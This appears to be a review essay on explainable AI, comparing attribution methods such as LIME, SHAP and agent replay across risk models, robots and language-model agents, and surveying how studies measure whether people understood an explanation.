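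There is less evidence that contrastive explanations from a robot help people more than other kinds. In *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?*, Taschdjian (2020) describes a pilot study in which a robot had folded a shirt inside out. Three groups of online participants each saw one kind of explanation for the mistake (contrastive, causal or example-based) and chose between text, icons and charts. Text was the most popular format in all three groups, with the clearest lead in the contrastive group. But no one chose between a contrastive explanation and a causal one, so the study can't show which is better.

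### A framework designed around the listener

*A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Matarese, Rea and Sciutti, 2021) turns the listener argument into a design. For example, a household robot takes some clothes out of a laundry hamper and leaves the rest, and its owner asks why it didn't take them all. An interpreter module splits the question into a fact (it left some clothes) and a foil (it took everything). A generation module looks for chains of causes that connect the two, keeps those that fit the situation and the gaps in the owner's knowledge, and filters them down to one. The filter can favour recent causes and causes that someone could have controlled, as people tend to do. The last module sets the wording and selects speech or a screen, and the owner hears that the robot is washing only the delicates.

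Matarese and colleagues believe that the framework could in theory support any AI technique, although they had not yet implemented it. They add that the generation module would need the most customisation. A developer could therefore reuse the parts that deal with the person almost unchanged when switching from the laundry robot to the flight agent, but would need a new way to establish why the agent did what it did. They also expect the framework to work better with systems that allow some interaction.

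This division of labour shows that the listener argument does not prove an explanation faithful. An explanation can address the right foil, name a single well-chosen cause and use everyday language, yet be as unfaithful as the flight agent's claim that it chose the afternoon flight for its price.

The habits that people bring to a machine can also mislead them. Thellman and de Graaf report an experiment in which 155 people watched a video of someone trying to trick a robot called Pepper by moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked away. When explaining what the robot did, 19 percent of the viewers credited it with a belief that the person was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots mostly lack such beliefs, since they work with information about the objects around them and not about people's minds. The same viewers were less willing to accept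 unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task. If Pepper had given them the explanation they expected, it would have reinforced their mistake.

### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

One argument is that model-agnostic methods can serve many kinds of system because they treat each one as a black box. An engineer changes the inputs and records the outputs, without needing to examine the system's internals. LIME and SHAP both work this way in their general forms. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) gives their full names as Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations and SHapley Additive exPlanations.

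LIME explains one output by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour near that case. For a patient with a high risk score, it makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs each of them through the risk program. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the program's outputs on those copies as well as possible. The weights in the formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks

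ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the system, x is the case and g is a candidate simple model. The term L measures how badly g matches f on the altered copies, π_x gives nearby copies more weight, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The system itself appears only as f, which the method needs to run but not to understand.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. The method asks how much the output changes when an input joins a set S of inputs that are already present, and averages this over all such sets:

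φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the full set of n inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present, and φ_i is the score for input i. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a simplified risk program uses two facts, A (the patient smokes) and B (the patient has high blood pressure). Its output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both. The facts can be added in only two orders.

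| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| B, then A | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Smoking therefore gets a score of 0.4 and blood pressure 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Alone, smoking would add only 0.3 and blood pressure 0.1. Together they add an extra 0.2, which the method divides equally between them.

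LIME can give slightly different numbers for the same program, depending on how it weights the combinations. If it uses all four combinations and halves a copy's weight for each fact removed, the best-fitting weighted sum gives smoking about 0.43 and blood pressure about 0.23. If it weights all four equally, the result is 0.4 and 0.2 again. Both are valid summaries of the same outputs, and the person who sets up the method chooses the weighting.

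Applying either method to a real system also requires choosing what to substitute for a missing input, since most programs won't accept a record with the blood pressure left blank. SHAP commonly uses values from other patients and averages the results. The number of combinations doubles with each input, reaching more than a million with twenty inputs, so practical versions of SHAP use a sample or a shortcut.

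### From patient records to words, tools and corridors

The main argument for transfer is that the Shapley formula requires only three things, none of them specific to patients or predictions. Anyone can compute the scores if they have a list of parts that can be included or left out, a number that describes the outcome, and a way to rerun the system with different combinations of those parts.

Language models were an obvious next step, with words or tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as the parts. *Responsible LLM Deployment* treats this as an established use of LIME and SHAP and cites work that applied SHAP to models including BERT, Mistral and Llama. *llmSHAP* (2025) cautions that the Shapley value assumes the same input always gives the same output, whereas users generally run language models with some deliberate randomness. A change in the output may therefore be unrelated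 to the word that the engineer removed. Repeating each run and averaging the results would help, but running a language model and computing Shapley values both already take a lot of computation.

Horovicz (2025), in *AgentSHAP*, applied the Shapley formula to language-model agents, treating the agent's tools as the players. The method runs the agent with different subsets of its tools, compares the responses and gives each tool a score. It tests only a sample of the subsets, because even ten tools have 1,024 possible combinations. Horovicz expects the method to work with GPT, Claude, Llama or any other language model because it doesn't need access to the model's weights. In experiments on API-Bank, a collection of tool-use tasks, the scores were consistent between runs and separated relevant tools from irrelevant ones. The same family of methods includes TokenSHAP, which scores pieces of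 text, and PixelSHAP, which scores regions of an image.

Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in their review *TRiSM for Agentic AI*, propose adapting LIME and SHAP to systems in which several agents work together. A "feature" could then be part of an agent's context or a signal from another agent. They did not run benchmark tests of the proposal.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital delivery robot, because its planner also has inputs and outputs. An engineer could delete the linen cart from the robot's map, run the planner again and see whether it still chooses the outer corridor. Testing the whole robot this way would again require a simulator. So would testing the flight agent, which would otherwise buy a real ticket each time the method tried another subset of tools.

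### When the scores don't answer the question

Even when all of this works, people may not learn what they want to know from the scores. Suppose a linen cart and a bed are both in the main corridor, and the robot takes the outer corridor instead. The engineer records the outcome as 1 if the robot makes the detour and 0 if it doesn't. If either obstacle alone blocks the corridor, the outcome is 1 with the cart, the bed or both. If the robot can get past one obstacle but not two, the outcome is 1 only with both.

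The cart and the bed each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in both versions. But the nurse who wants to clear the way has to move both obstacles in the first version and only one in the second. The calculation is correct both times, but it divides up responsibility for the detour, and the nurse needs to know what to change.

Miller's account helps explain the gap. For Miller, an explanation takes more than a list of causes. It also depends on the foil, which is the alternative the listener has in mind, and on a choice of what to mention. In the risk program, the contribution of blood pressure depends on the foil. Its Shapley score is 0.2, but if the doctor asks why this patient scored 0.8 when another smoker with normal blood pressure scored 0.5, blood pressure accounts for the whole difference of 0.3. A system could use Miller's ideas to identify the foil and then choose a calculation that fits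 it, much as the interpreter and generation modules do in the framework by Matarese and colleagues.

Scoring the flight agent's tools would show where the agent lost the noon limit no better than scoring words would. Chaduvula and colleagues list awareness of tools and state among the things standard LIME and SHAP lack. An engineer could get closer to an answer by scoring every step of the run. But the steps depend on each other, so removing the fare check may change everything the agent does afterwards, and the score for that step would then partly describe a different run.

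## The case that explanations depend on the system or the setting

There are two independent objections to the idea that explanation methods transfer between systems. The first is that systems differ in what needs explaining. A method that explains a risk score may be of little help to someone puzzled by a detour or a purchase, and even a perfect score for every step of the flight agent's run might not answer the traveller's question. The second is that people may come to understand a system mainly by using it. If so, an explanation that works at a clinic's computer could fail in its waiting room, even if the software is the same.

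### Explaining goals and explaining data

*Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of explanation. Data-driven explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's decision in terms of the data that went into it. In goal-driven explanation, an agent explains its actions to a lay user, often by citing its goals and beliefs. The risk program calls for a data-driven explanation and the delivery robot for a goal-driven one, such as that it has to reach the ward by seven and has found the fire door locked.

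These explanations use different information. In nine of the 62 papers that Anjomshoae and colleagues reviewed, the agent had a belief-desire-intention design, meaning that it stores its beliefs and goals as explicit entries and uses them to choose actions. Such an agent can explain an action largely by reporting the relevant entries, much as MYCIN could report its rules. A neural network that scores disease risk has no such entries to report. An engineer could run LIME on a belief-desire-intention agent, but LIME would only estimate from outside what the agent could have reported directly.

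Goal-driven systems also need explanations because people tend to attribute goals and beliefs to them. Anjomshoae and colleagues warn that a user who gets no explanation will make one up, and that a wrong guess can put the user's safety at risk. This concern hardly applies to a risk score.

This objection separates systems by whether they pursue goals, whether or not they have a physical body. Of the 62 papers in the review, 34 were about virtual agents and 28 about robots. Explanation methods could therefore still transfer between the delivery robot and the flight agent, which both pursue a goal. A language-model agent is harder to classify, because its task is goal-driven but its mechanism is data-driven. The traveller's request is part of the input text, but the agent usually has no separate store of goals that determines what it does next. The review covers papers up to 2018, well before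 such agents were common.

It is also better evidence that two research communities diverged than that their methods fail when applied to other systems or settings. About a third of the papers included no evaluation, and 22 did not specify the design that produced their explanations.

### Why a heatmap suits a humanoid robot poorly

Weber and Wermter (2020) argue in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* that many explanation methods for neural networks are unusable on humanoid robots without changes. Their robot, NICO, has cameras for eyes, microphones for ears and touch sensors in its hands, and it communicates through speech, gestures and an LED face.

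Suppose someone asks the robot NICO for one of several objects and it picks up the wrong one. It may have misunderstood the command or misrecognised the object. Attribution can help with the command because it scores words, and NICO can tell the person which words it treated as important. For the camera image, attribution scores pixels, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap over the picture. NICO has no screen for a heatmap, and reading out thousands of pixel scores would be impractical. Even on a screen, a highlighted patch might reflect the object's colour, its outline or something next to it.

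Another problem is that a heatmap covers only one decision. Weber and Wermter point out that an agent that explains one decision may not decide the same way in a similar situation, but someone working next to a robot mainly needs to know what it will do next. A robot like NICO is also both goal-driven and data-driven, because it combines explicit goals with neural networks for perception. If it explains its goals in sentences and its perception in heatmaps, the person next to it has to work out how the two fit together.

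Weber and Wermter offer these as arguments, not as results from a user study, and one of them is now weaker. A model that handles both images and text can describe a highlighted region in words, so a robot doesn't need a screen to show it. But the description may be wrong about which aspect of the region mattered, so the gap between pixels and concepts remains. They propose extracting rules and relations from the network so that a robot can say them aloud and a person can question them.

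In one of their examples, an explanation method does transfer to a robot, but it is used to locate objects rather than to explain the system's answers. The robot, NICO, has an image classifier that can recognise an apple but not locate it. A heatmap method called Grad-CAM finds the part of the image that led to the answer "apple", and software draws a box around that part so that the robot can reach for it.

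### One output or a whole run

The difference between the systems is easiest to see in the notation of Chaduvula and colleagues, with y = f(x) for a static predictor and a trajectory of states s, actions a and observations o for an agent. Leaving randomness aside, two rules generate the trajectory:

a_t = π(s_t)  and  s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

Here π is how the agent chooses an action, and u is how it updates its state after seeing the result. An engineer who applies attribution at one step treats π as f and s_t as x. This leaves out u and takes the current state as given.

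Suppose the flight agent works from short notes, which it rewrites at the start of each step before it acts:

| Step | Agent's notes | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a replacement flight landing before noon | Search for flights | The search times out |
| 2 | Find a replacement flight landing before noon; search again | Search for flights | Nine flights, three landing before noon |
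| 3 | Replacement flight; nine found | Read the fare rules | The old ticket is refundable |
| 4 | Replacement flight; nine found; old ticket refundable | Cancel the old booking | Refund confirmed |
| 5 | Replacement flight; nine found; old booking cancelled | Buy the cheapest flight | Ticket issued, landing at 4 p.m. |

At step 5, attribution would correctly give the price a high score, because the agent did choose on price. The word "noon" would get no score because it is no longer in the notes. The explanation would be faithful to step 5 but would not show the mistake, which happened at step 3.

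Chaduvula and colleagues list questions that make sense only for a trajectory, such as why an agent chose a tool, gave up a strategy, carried a wrong state forward or failed to recover from an error. In this run, the traveller might ask when the noon limit disappeared, and why the agent didn't check its choice before cancelling the old booking, when the mistake was still easy to fix. These questions don't apply to the risk program, because it takes no earlier action that could go wrong and has no later chance to recover.

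*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things that a request to explain an agent's behaviour could be about: the behaviour itself, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left if the floor marking is blue and on the right if it is yellow, and both ways take equally long. The marking influences the robot's behaviour but not the outcome. Visiting hours might influence only the prediction, if they make the robot expect to arrive later but don't change its route. Beechey and colleagues found that earlier uses of Shapley values on reinforcement learning agents often mixed up these targets and did not explain outcomes at all. This supports the view that explanations depend on the setting, but their framework also supports the reply that a method can be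 adapted, because it uses a separate Shapley calculation for each target.

### What it costs to adapt a method

The reply is that an engineer can adapt a method step by step, as long as each explanation comes with the agent's options and its state at the time. Chaduvula and colleagues, who found in experiments that attribution was unreliable for locating failures in agents' runs, propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" that contains an explanation, the evidence behind it and a check on its reliability. The contents of these three parts would differ almost entirely between a program that classifies job adverts and an agent that books flights. For the classifier, they would be feature scores, the advert with its predicted label, and a test of whether the ranking of features survives small changes to the text. For the agent, they would be a trace that links its reasoning to its tool calls, the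 request with everything the agent observed, and a replay of the run.

Removing or changing one of an agent's steps alters everything after it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a method based on this. An engineer returns the agent to its exact state before a given step, lets it decide again and runs it to the end. A language model may decide differently each time, so the engineer repeats this many times and counts the failures.

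Suppose the engineer does this 100 times for each of the flight agent's five steps. When the agent restarts from step 1, 2 or 3, it usually keeps the noon limit, and only 20 of the 100 runs end with a late flight. When it restarts from step 4 or 5, all 100 runs end with one. Repeating step 1 or 2 also repeats step 3, which is the only reason the first three steps look equally important. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a clear difference, which here is step 3, when the limit dropped out of the notes.

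Explaining one bad booking this way takes 500 partial runs. The engineer also needs a complete record of the model's instructions, tools and messages at every step, and even then a model on a provider's servers may not give the same output for the same input. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and real tools with side effects are outside the method's scope. Someone would have to build a mock airline system that responds sensibly to searches and cancellations the agent never made in the original run, and errors in that system could make the explanation wrong.

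Some failures require two mistakes. If the agent lost the noon limit and also skipped a final check, repeating either step might save the booking, so each would look fully to blame. Shah uses Shapley values to divide the blame. In an artificial test that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91. This is a good check of the calculation, but the correct answer is rarely known for real agents.

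Shapley values also require testing many combinations of the parts being scored. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used them to score the steps in an agent's written instructions for a task. To limit the number of runs, the method reuses results from combinations that differ by one step and makes new runs where the results still vary most. Liu and colleagues describe its scores as biased estimates meant for ranking the steps. On tasks short enough to compute exact values, removing the top-ranked steps clearly lowered the agent's success rate, so the Shapley values did identify steps that mattered.

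So the differences between systems make transfer take more time and computation, but they don't rule it out. The developer of an agent that often books the wrong flight might well accept 500 runs to find out why, but a traveller at the gate can't wait that long for an explanation.

### Understanding through use

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, object to transfer on different grounds. They argue that people understand a system when they can act on it and see dependable results, and they reject the idea that an explanation is something to extract from a model and show to a user. They call their view embodied explainability. The term follows Paul Dourish, a researcher in human-computer interaction, who holds that people create meaning by doing things in a practical situation, including with a screen and a keyboard. A form on a laptop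 can therefore be embodied in this sense, and a humanoid robot may not be if it only recites its reasons.

Their main example is an imaginary urgent-care clinic that must decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. The clinic gives 1 point for an abnormal ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), 1 point for elevated troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood) and 0.5 points for being over 65. It subtracts 1 point if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Patients with at least 2 points get a same-day appointment with the specialist.

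A nurse, Priya, enters the details of a patient over 65 who has an abnormal ECG and a pending troponin result. The first two rows below follow Pafla and colleagues, and the other two apply the same rule to variations.

| Case | Calculation | Score | Fast track? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin pending | 1.0 + 0 + 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Troponin elevated | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Troponin elevated, but the patient is 60 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
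| Troponin elevated, with a clear non-cardiac cause | 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 1.0 | 1.5 | No |

When Dana, a doctor, asks why the patient is now on the fast track, Priya answers that the ECG is abnormal and the troponin is elevated. The third row shows why she can leave out the patient's age. The staff already think in terms of these factors, and anyone can change one and know exactly what will happen to the score. They can also see that the rule treats a pending result as a normal one, which is a weakness.

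The clinic later adds a chatbot. It receives the same information, recommends the fast track, and cites the patient's age and ECG. Dana asks what would reverse the recommendation, and it suggests a normal troponin result together with a less worrying ECG. When she asks about troponin alone, it says that depends on the overall picture, but it would still lean towards the fast track. After Priya enters the elevated result, both the recommendation and the reasons change, but the staff can't trace the change to the one field she edited. The chatbot's answers sound sensible, but none of them constrains what it will recommend later.

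This comparison slightly favors the points rule, because the rule has only four inputs. A rule with four hundred inputs would be just as fixed but much harder to follow. "It depends on the overall picture" may also be a fair description of a model that weighs many things together. But Dana asked a precise question about one change and got no answer that the staff could rely on.

### Stated reasons that don't bind the system

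Experiments have found much the same problem as in the invented clinic example. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven language models simple records and asked for a prediction, such as whether someone of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000 a year. They then asked each model to change the record so that it would have predicted the opposite, and tested the changed record on the same model in a new conversation. On the income task, these changes reversed the prediction 97 percent of the time on average, but only 36 percent when the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work.

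The 97 percent is less impressive because the models often made far larger changes than necessary. On a heart-disease task, the changes OpenAI's o3 proposed always reversed its prediction, but they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data. A doctor who asked how far a patient's blood pressure would have to fall to change the prediction could get a figure that was far lower than necessary, or one that wouldn't change it.

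Larger models may be better at explaining their own decisions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that their own classification would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Asking a model to first name its main reasons made its edits look more like human reasoning but tended to make them less faithful. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The models in both studies are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

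A model's stated reasons can help people predict its behavior even if the model doesn't always follow them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations made people better at predicting a model's answers to altered questions, although the size of the benefit depended on the type of alteration. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that self-explanations improve such predictions, which it treats as the test of whether an explanation is faithful. This might be enough for someone who wants a rough idea of how a chatbot behaves. But Dana needs to know whether one test result changes one patient's treatment, and could find out more reliably by entering the altered record in a new conversation. Each conversation would show the effect of only one change, whereas the staff can use the points rule to work out the effects of all the changes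 in advance.

### Explaining as a joint activity

A related view treats explaining as a social practice in which the explainer and the listener build an understanding together. Miller also regards explanation as social, but this view puts more weight on what changes during the conversation. The explainer watches for signs of confusion and adjusts the explanation to what the listener can already follow. The listener may not know at the start what needs explaining. For example, a nurse may ask the delivery robot why it is late, then realise on hearing about the locked fire door that the real worry is whether tomorrow's medicine will be late too.

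If this is right, an explanation loses something when a developer takes it out of the conversation and reuses it elsewhere as a finished product. Its meaning can also depend on the listener's social role. A robot's explanation about a locked door may be a complete answer for a nurse but an evasive one for a manager deciding whether to keep the robot.

The clinic example doesn't fit this view well. A chatbot can answer follow-up questions and rephrase its answers, as a conversation partner should, but its later behavior need not match what it said. The points rule is completely dependable but can't detect that Dana is confused. The clinic gets a good explanation partly because Priya talks with Dana herself.

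Pafla and colleagues use another imaginary scene, in a waiting room, to illustrate how much explanations depend on their setting. The screen starts showing ticket numbers out of order, and people begin to argue. An AI assistant displays a message that it has applied a triage override, with reasons such as "higher risk", but this doesn't calm them. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, the next two calls will be emergencies, and the normal order will resume with number 10. She points to a banner that will show any further exceptions, and people sit down again.

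The assistant's reasons might have satisfied a doctor reviewing the decision later, but the patients needed to know what would happen next. The assistant might have done as well as the clerk if it had known about the accident. Pafla and colleagues agree that more context can help, but only if it lets the system take part in the situation and respond to what follows. That condition seems too demanding here, since much of the clerk's message could have been on the screen from the start. Much of the failure came from choosing the wrong content, which a designer could correct without involving the assistant more deeply in the queue.

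### Giving software something to edit

Pafla and colleagues limit their criticism to open-ended chat. They accept that software could become explainable in their sense if it showed people tool records, simulators or an editable internal state, and they call this a promising direction.

The flight agent could have a panel with fields for the latest arrival time, the budget and the airline. The traveller would see "before noon" disappear at step 3 and could put it back. Whether this helps depends on how the software uses the fields. If it only adds them to the language model's input, the agent may still ignore them. If ordinary program code blocks the purchase of any flight that lands after the stated time, the traveller can rely on the noon limit as firmly as Priya relies on the value of a troponin result. The agent's reasons for choosing among the remaining flights might still be unclear.

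This would transfer a design principle more than an explanation method. Developers would have to decide for each system which fields people need and then make the software obey them. Putting a chatbot on top of a system that people could otherwise inspect also carries a risk. Pafla and colleagues note that the chatbot's wording can obscure the dependable relationship underneath, as might happen if Priya's colleagues asked a chatbot about the score instead of looking at the form.

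### Looking inside the model

Pafla and colleagues doubt that studying a language model's internals will give its users what they need. Their case study is Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, which trace how features (patterns of activity inside the model) combine to produce an answer. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the graph shows it going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The method produced an interpretable graph for only about 35 percent of prompts, and Anthropic's researchers had to sort features into meaningful groups by hand. Pafla and colleagues argue that categories like "Texas" come partly from the researchers, who may then mistake them for the model's own concepts.

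However, researchers can test their labels. If suppressing the "Texas" features stops the model from answering "Austin", the label has some predictive value, regardless of who chose it. Anthropic's researchers used such interventions to check their graphs.

The work may also be useful to developers even if it never helps a nurse. Pafla and colleagues accept that many explanation methods work for experts who debug or audit a system. A developer who wants to know why a chatbot misjudges chest pain can try dozens of similar prompts and study the roughly one-third that produce readable graphs. Priya has only one patient, and the graph for that patient's prompt would probably be unreadable.

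## How to tell whether an explanation was understood

Two researchers can show the same explanation to the same people and disagree about whether it worked, because one asks participants how satisfied they are and the other asks them to predict what the system will do next. A good part of the disagreement over whether explanation methods transfer between systems comes from this difference in measurement. For example, a method moved from a robot to a chatbot may keep its good ratings but lose most of its value for prediction, so studies that measure only one of these can reach opposite conclusions.

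### Asking people how well they understood

The easiest measure is a questionnaire. Participants rate how satisfying or complete an explanation was, how well they understand the system, or how much they trust it, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. These ratings matter in themselves, since people may switch off a robot that annoys them, but participants often can't judge what the questionnaire asks about. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, the study of the robot guide dog, participants rated one version of the spoken messages as significantly more complete than a sparser one. They could tell that the robot was giving them more information, but because they wore eye masks or had impaired vision, they couldn't tell which obstacles it had left out.

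People can also feel that their understanding has improved when it has not. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked for up to five weeks alongside a robot that patrolled patients' rooms and raised alarms. The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions, such as what the robot does after it finds a door closed, and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers separated the features that each person had had some chance to learn about from those they had not.

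After an introductory tutorial, average confidence about features the tutorial had not covered rose from 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of correct answers rose from 0.24 to 0.30, which could be due to chance. Over the following weeks, people who spent more hours logged in to the robot's app tended to be more confident about the features they couldn't have learned about (correlation 0.30) and to do worse on questions about them (correlation −0.40). Their scores were close to the one in five expected from guessing. Measuring confidence alone would have suggested steady progress. Only about 15 people answered in each round, so the figures are rough.

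Ratings of a robot may also depend more on whether it explains itself than on what it says. Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022), in *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, showed 92 people videos of two simulated NICO robots playing a harder version of noughts and crosses. In two of the three groups, one robot explained its moves and the other only announced them. Viewers found the explaining robot more lively and human-like, but the explanations did not raise its ratings for competence or intelligence. Both robots used the same program to choose their moves, so viewers who thought them equally competent were right. The explanations came from twelve hand-written rules that justified a move after a neural network had picked it, and the ratings could not show whether those rules matched how the network chose.

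### Getting the job done

Task success and speed measure behaviour, which makes them harder to inflate. The nurse either moves the linen cart and the medicine arrives, or not. But success doesn't require much understanding, since someone can move the cart when a robot asks without knowing why the robot can't push it. Speed is even more ambiguous, because people who ignore an explanation finish sooner than people who think about it. In their 2023 review, *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out that if an explanation is meant to help people check a decision, they should take longer to approve the decision and catch more errors. Such an explanation would score badly on speed but well on errors caught.

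The review of social cues by Wallkötter and colleagues sorted results for robots and other embodied agents under trust, robustness and efficiency. Trust was measured by people's own ratings. Robustness meant avoiding failures, and efficiency meant finishing quickly or in few steps. A paper could appear under more than one measure.

| Measure | Better with explanations | Worse | No significant difference | No statistical test |
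|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Robustness | 10 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Efficiency | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

No paper reported a negative effect, which is a little suspicious, since researchers may be less keen to write up explanations that confused people. Also, 13 of the 41 entries have no statistical test behind them, including almost half of those for trust. Researchers devised many of the trust scales themselves. The trust category also included people's ratings of how well they could predict the robot, which are closer to a feeling of understanding than to trust. The results for efficiency are mixed, and Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that the time people need to take in an explanation may cancel out the time it saves.

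The search behind this tally ended in 2019, so the tally describes the field around 2020. It gives reasonable evidence that explanations helped people and robots avoid failures, and much weaker evidence about comprehension. Newer reviews focus more on how researchers measure success than on counting successes. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024) selected 22 papers on methods for generating robot explanations. Only 11 proposed a way to evaluate the explanations, and 18 tested their method only in simulation. The selection favoured papers that included an experiment or evaluated their explanations, so the share of papers in the whole field that propose an evaluation is probably lower than half.

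*Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) discusses studies of robots that reason about what people believe. People often find such robots more helpful or trustworthy, but none of these studies used criteria made for explanations. Papers on user studies with robots also often leave out details that others need to judge or repeat the work, so *The RUSH Checklist*, which comes from a two-round survey of experts, lists what they should report.

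### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Researchers can count how often people follow a system's advice. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, call this behaviour reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. The count can be badly misleading unless researchers separate the cases in which the system was right from those in which it was wrong.

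Suppose a program recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 80. One group of users sees explanation A, and a similar group sees explanation B. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation chooses the right option.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (out of 80) | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (out of 20) | 18 | 5 |
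| All answers accepted | 94 | 77 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 2 | 15 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 2 = 78 | 72 + 15 = 87 |

A researcher who judges success by how many answers users accept would choose explanation A, by 94 to 77. Counting correct final decisions instead would favor B, by 87 to 78. Users with A did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer from the program, which would have given them 80 correct decisions. They showed overreliance, accepting 90 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 25 percent for B. B led to slightly more underreliance, with users rejecting 10 percent of the right answers, compared with 5 percent for A.

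A can still be the better explanation for a different program. If a developer moved both explanations to a program that is right in 95 of 100 cases, and users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, A would lead to about 91 correct decisions and B to about 89, because B's users would have few wrong answers to catch. A does better than B once the program is right more than about 93 percent of the time. So the ranking of two explanations can reverse after a transfer even if people read them exactly as before. It can also reverse if some mistakes do more harm than others. In the original example, A would be preferable if rejecting a right answer did more than 3.25 times as much harm as accepting a wrong one.

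The split still doesn't prove that anyone understood the explanation. A doctor who already knows the right answer will reject a wrong one without reading the reasons, so a study needs a third group that sees the program's answers with no explanation. It also needs cases with a known right answer, which are much harder to find in a hospital than in a quiz.

### Predicting what the system will do

Prediction tests come closest to measuring comprehension as defined here. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output. This can be too easy, because an explanation such as "the risk is high because the patient smokes" already states the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts the output for a changed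 input, such as the same patient as a non-smoker. The 2023 survey by Wachowiak and colleagues uses the same name for a different task, in which the person says what would have to change for the system to give the correct output. Two studies of "counterfactual simulation" may therefore test different skills.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth tested how well people could predict a language model's answers. The model, GPT-4, answered yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, like whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers took 50 questions and made seven changed versions of each. Some versions added a fact, swapped a word, replaced "all" with "some" or reversed an assumption, and language models wrote the rest. For each version, the 28 participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original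 question and predicted its answer to the changed one. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions called GPT-4 a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer rather than give their own.

With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or by about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that rise may have come from participants seeing the explanations only in the second phase. Explanations helped most (by 6 percentage points) when the changed question supplied an extra fact, and slightly reduced accuracy on the questions GPT-3.5 had written. When the question reversed an assumption, participants were right 36 percent of the time without explanations and 40 percent with them, both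 below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Participants also wrote down their reasoning. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a convincing detail misled them. One participant saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police officers' work dangerous.

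Hong and Roth repeated the test with language models in place of people, and the benefit looked much larger, at roughly 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people had also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, and random guessing would have matched half the time. Language models were therefore poor substitutes for human participants, at least in this test.

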